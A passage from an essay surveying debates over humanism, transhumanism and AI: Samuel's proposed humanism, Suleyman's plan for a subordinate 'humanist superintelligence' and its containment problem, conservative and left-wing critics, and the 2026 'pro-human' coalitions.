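Samuel proposes a new humanism that begins by asking what we want our species to become. It would accept some kinds of augmentation and reject others, and would offer a hopeful picture of the future to compete with the successionists'. This humanism could draw on *The AI Mirror* (2024), in which Vallor borrows the term "autofabrication" from the Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset, who thought that human beings have to make themselves through their choices. On this view, the thing to protect is people's ability to keep choosing.

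Together these ideas suggest two tests for a new technology: whether it is good for the people who will live with it, and whether they can reverse the choice later. The magnetic implants Samuel mentions, which give people a sixth sense, would pass easily if a doctor could remove them. Handing control of the world to a superintelligence would fail the second test. Genetic changes that pass to all future generations are harder to judge, because nobody can ask the people they will affect.

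The tests aren't foolproof. A brain implant might change its user's tastes so that she was glad to have it, which would make her approval poor evidence that she had chosen well. Samuel's question also assumes a "we" who can answer it, which Sutton would dispute. But people don't need to agree on everything to forbid a few irreversible changes and leave the rest to individuals, as most societies already do with medicine.

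### A superintelligence that stays a servant

In November 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, announced a new team at Microsoft to build what he calls humanist superintelligence. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), he writes that "humans matter more than AI" and wants systems with limited autonomy that mostly work on particular problems. In *Toward Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), a shorter piece for Project Syndicate, he adds that AI must forever remain "unequivocally subordinate to humanity".

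Taken literally, this would rule out a good deal:

- a general system that improves itself without limit and chooses its own purposes;
- any successor to humanity, even a wise and happy one;
- any system that is more capable but that people can't control. Suleyman told Albergotti (2025), in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, that accelerating at all costs would be a "crazy suicide mission".

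The word "forever" raises Sutton's question of why anyone would want to keep greater beings subservient. Suleyman could avoid it by never building machines that can feel. In August 2025 he had already urged companies not to build machines that even seem conscious.

His best example of a limited system is medical. Microsoft's diagnostic program solved 85 per cent of a set of difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while doctors working without colleagues or textbooks solved about 20 per cent. A program like this can save lives without controlling anything. But he also wants to give everyone an AI companion that helps them learn, get things done and feel supported. That covers most of life, so it is hard to see what its domain would exclude. A company could also build the general system he wants to avoid by connecting a medical system, an energy system and a companion.

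Suleyman admits that nobody he has met has a reassuring answer to how people could control a self-improving superintelligence, which they would have to contain constantly, for ever. If containment had a 1 per cent chance of failing each year, it would have about a 37 per cent chance of lasting a century. That is a strong reason to avoid building such a system. But he also acknowledges that less safe systems may develop faster, so his restraint won't protect anyone unless other companies share it.

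Microsoft has commercial reasons for caution. Suleyman told Bloomberg (2025) that 90 per cent of S&P 500 companies use Microsoft's email and office software, and that they trust Microsoft because it has been careful. But Microsoft also owned about 27 per cent of OpenAI after OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, so it stands to profit from general superintelligence as well as from Suleyman's limited kind.

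### Conservatives, for and against the exceptional

Gregory Conti, who teaches politics at Princeton, fears that AI will leave people with nothing great to do. In July 2026 Marco Rubio, the US Secretary of State, said that communism doesn't even sound good in theory, because it imagines a world without heroes or "men who rise above the rest". Conti (2026), in *The End of Vocation*, thinks this criticism applies even better to the ideology of "technological succession, or transhumanism". He argues that each problem AI solves leaves people one fewer chance to distinguish themselves, and he foresees "more science but fewer, or no, scientists".

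It is some comfort that people still play chess seriously long after computers became unbeatable. But people play chess to play well, while cancer research is meant to save patients, and no patient would agree to wait longer for a cure so that a human could discover it. Conti's argument is stronger for history or philosophy, where part of the point is to understand something yourself. He is less convincing when he treats succession and transhumanism as one ideology, because a transhumanist could propose making human scientists cleverer, which would leave them plenty of chances to rise above the rest.

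Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri, by contrast, speaks for ordinary people. He told the National Conservatism Conference on 4 September 2025 that transhumanists want to overcome "common limits, common weaknesses, common lives", and that this means "replacing common people" (Adams, 2025, *Hawley Decries Transhumanism as Elitists’ Contempt for Common People*). He uses "common" to mean both "widespread" and "ordinary". People can overcome a widespread weakness without replacing anybody, as doctors did when they eradicated smallpox.

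His warning about inequality is better. Faster, Please!, a newsletter that favours economic growth, dismisses the speech as thoroughly pessimistic but quotes him predicting a caste system with "genetically modified perfect humans ruling over imperfect ones". Transhumanists usually reply that new technology gets cheaper. Reading a human genome cost about $100 million in 2001 and less than $1,000 twenty years later.

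But suppose a new enhancement arrives every ten years, each one doubles people's abilities, and the poor always get it ten years after the rich. The poor would always be half as able as the rich, no matter how cheap the old versions became. A delay like that does little harm with mobile phones, but it could do a great deal of harm if enhanced people also wrote the laws and designed the next enhancement.

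Joe Allen, a former concert rigger who covered transhumanism for Steve Bannon's *War Room* podcast, opposes the movement on religious grounds. He thinks Christians should worry because transhumanists believe human inventions can supersede what God created, according to Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*. CNN reports that he told several hundred parishioners in a speech at First Baptist that the tech elite wanted to replace God with a "religion of AI". He does not object to modern technology in general, only to treating AI as a god that knows better than people what is good and true.

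Levandowski's church fits that description, but it was tiny, and asking a chatbot for tax advice isn't worship. The handover to morally reflective AIs that Bentham's Bulldog proposes comes closer, but it would involve testing the AIs first, which people don't usually do with a god.

Allen debated Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir, in Dallas in September 2026. Lonsdale compared AI to the railways and the first aeroplanes. Allen replied that billionaires were making the decisions and that people like him "were not consulted". He wanted the government to step in, an awkward position to argue before a right-wing audience. He also called data centres incubators for "algorithmic immigrants", which must have pleased some of the hard-right crowd but would repel most of his allies on the left. Smith (2026), in *AI loses a Dallas debate*, thought Allen dominated.

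### Who would own the merge?

Critics on the left ask who will own the technology and who will have to live with it. Lewis (2026), in *I have always seen myself as ‘progressive’*, wants to slow AI development and calls Amodei the "putative 'good' tech oligarch". Naomi Klein and Astra Taylor argued in April 2025 that the far right's governing ideology had become what a summary at BEST Futures calls a "supremacist survivalism", in which rich people prepare private refuges while the world gets worse for everyone else. Samuel similarly criticizes technologists who want to found space colonies or private cities beyond the reach of democratic governments.

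Ownership would matter even if the implants worked perfectly. Second Sight, a Californian company, sold retinal implants that gave blind people limited vision. It stopped making them in 2019 and nearly went bankrupt the next year, leaving more than 350 people with ageing devices in their eyes and almost no technical support. Someone who relied on an implant for part of their thinking could lose that part of their mind if the supplier went bankrupt.

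A public health service could supply implants free, which would solve the problem of price. Someone who objects only to private ownership should then be willing to accept the merge, much as Srnicek and Williams accepted automation. But a government that could read or adjust its citizens' thoughts might be more dangerous than a company that could. Users would need control of their own implants, including the right to inspect the software, switch the device off and have somebody else repair it.

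### Allies who disagree about enhancement

Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* asks readers which side they are on. In March 2026, faith groups, conservative broadcasters, trade unions and progressive campaigners issued a joint declaration of "pro-human" principles. Hardin (2026) announced it for the Future of Life Institute, whose president, Anthony Aguirre, called the movement an "immune response" to a race to replace humans. Randi Weingarten, who leads a large American teachers' union, helped draft the declaration, and Allen was also involved, according to The Verge.

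Allen also helped to start Humans First, a campaign group that launched the same month with separate left-wing and right-wing coalitions. NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI* reports that its left-wing leader had organised events for Kamala Harris and that its right-wing leader, Amy Kremer, had co-founded Women for Trump. About a month later, in April, Humans First became a conservative group led by Kremer, and Allen left because he wanted it to stay nonpartisan.

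Opponents call Humans First a front for rich effective altruists, because the Center for AI Safety incubated it and lent it money. Transformer, which discloses that its main funder has also supported the Center, interviewed people at one of the group's protests in New Jersey. They came from both parties and wanted to stop a data centre, and hardly any of them knew much about Humans First.

In a 2025 Pew poll that Transformer cites, 51 per cent of Democrats and 50 per cent of Republicans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. That is enough agreement for a campaign about data centres or child safety. Leo, Samuel and Allen also agree that a few companies shouldn't decide humanity's future without asking anyone else. But a movement that tried to define acceptable changes to the human body would have a much harder time.

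Companies such as Orchid and Nucleus Genomics already sell genetic scores that help parents choose between embryos. Catholics object because clinics discard the embryos that aren't chosen, whatever the scores predict. Hawley would see the beginnings of a caste system, while someone on the left might want the state to pay for everyone's tests. Savulescu's principle implies that parents ought to use the scores.

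People who oppose enhancement can more easily accept a brain implant that lets a paralysed man move a cursor, because it gives back something he lost. But suppose a later version gave an 80-year-old woman the memory she had at 30. Whether they should object depends on whether ageing is a disease, which the implant would cure, or an ordinary part of being human. A surgeon who gave her the implant would also find it hard to explain to a 30-year-old with a poor memory why she couldn't have it too.
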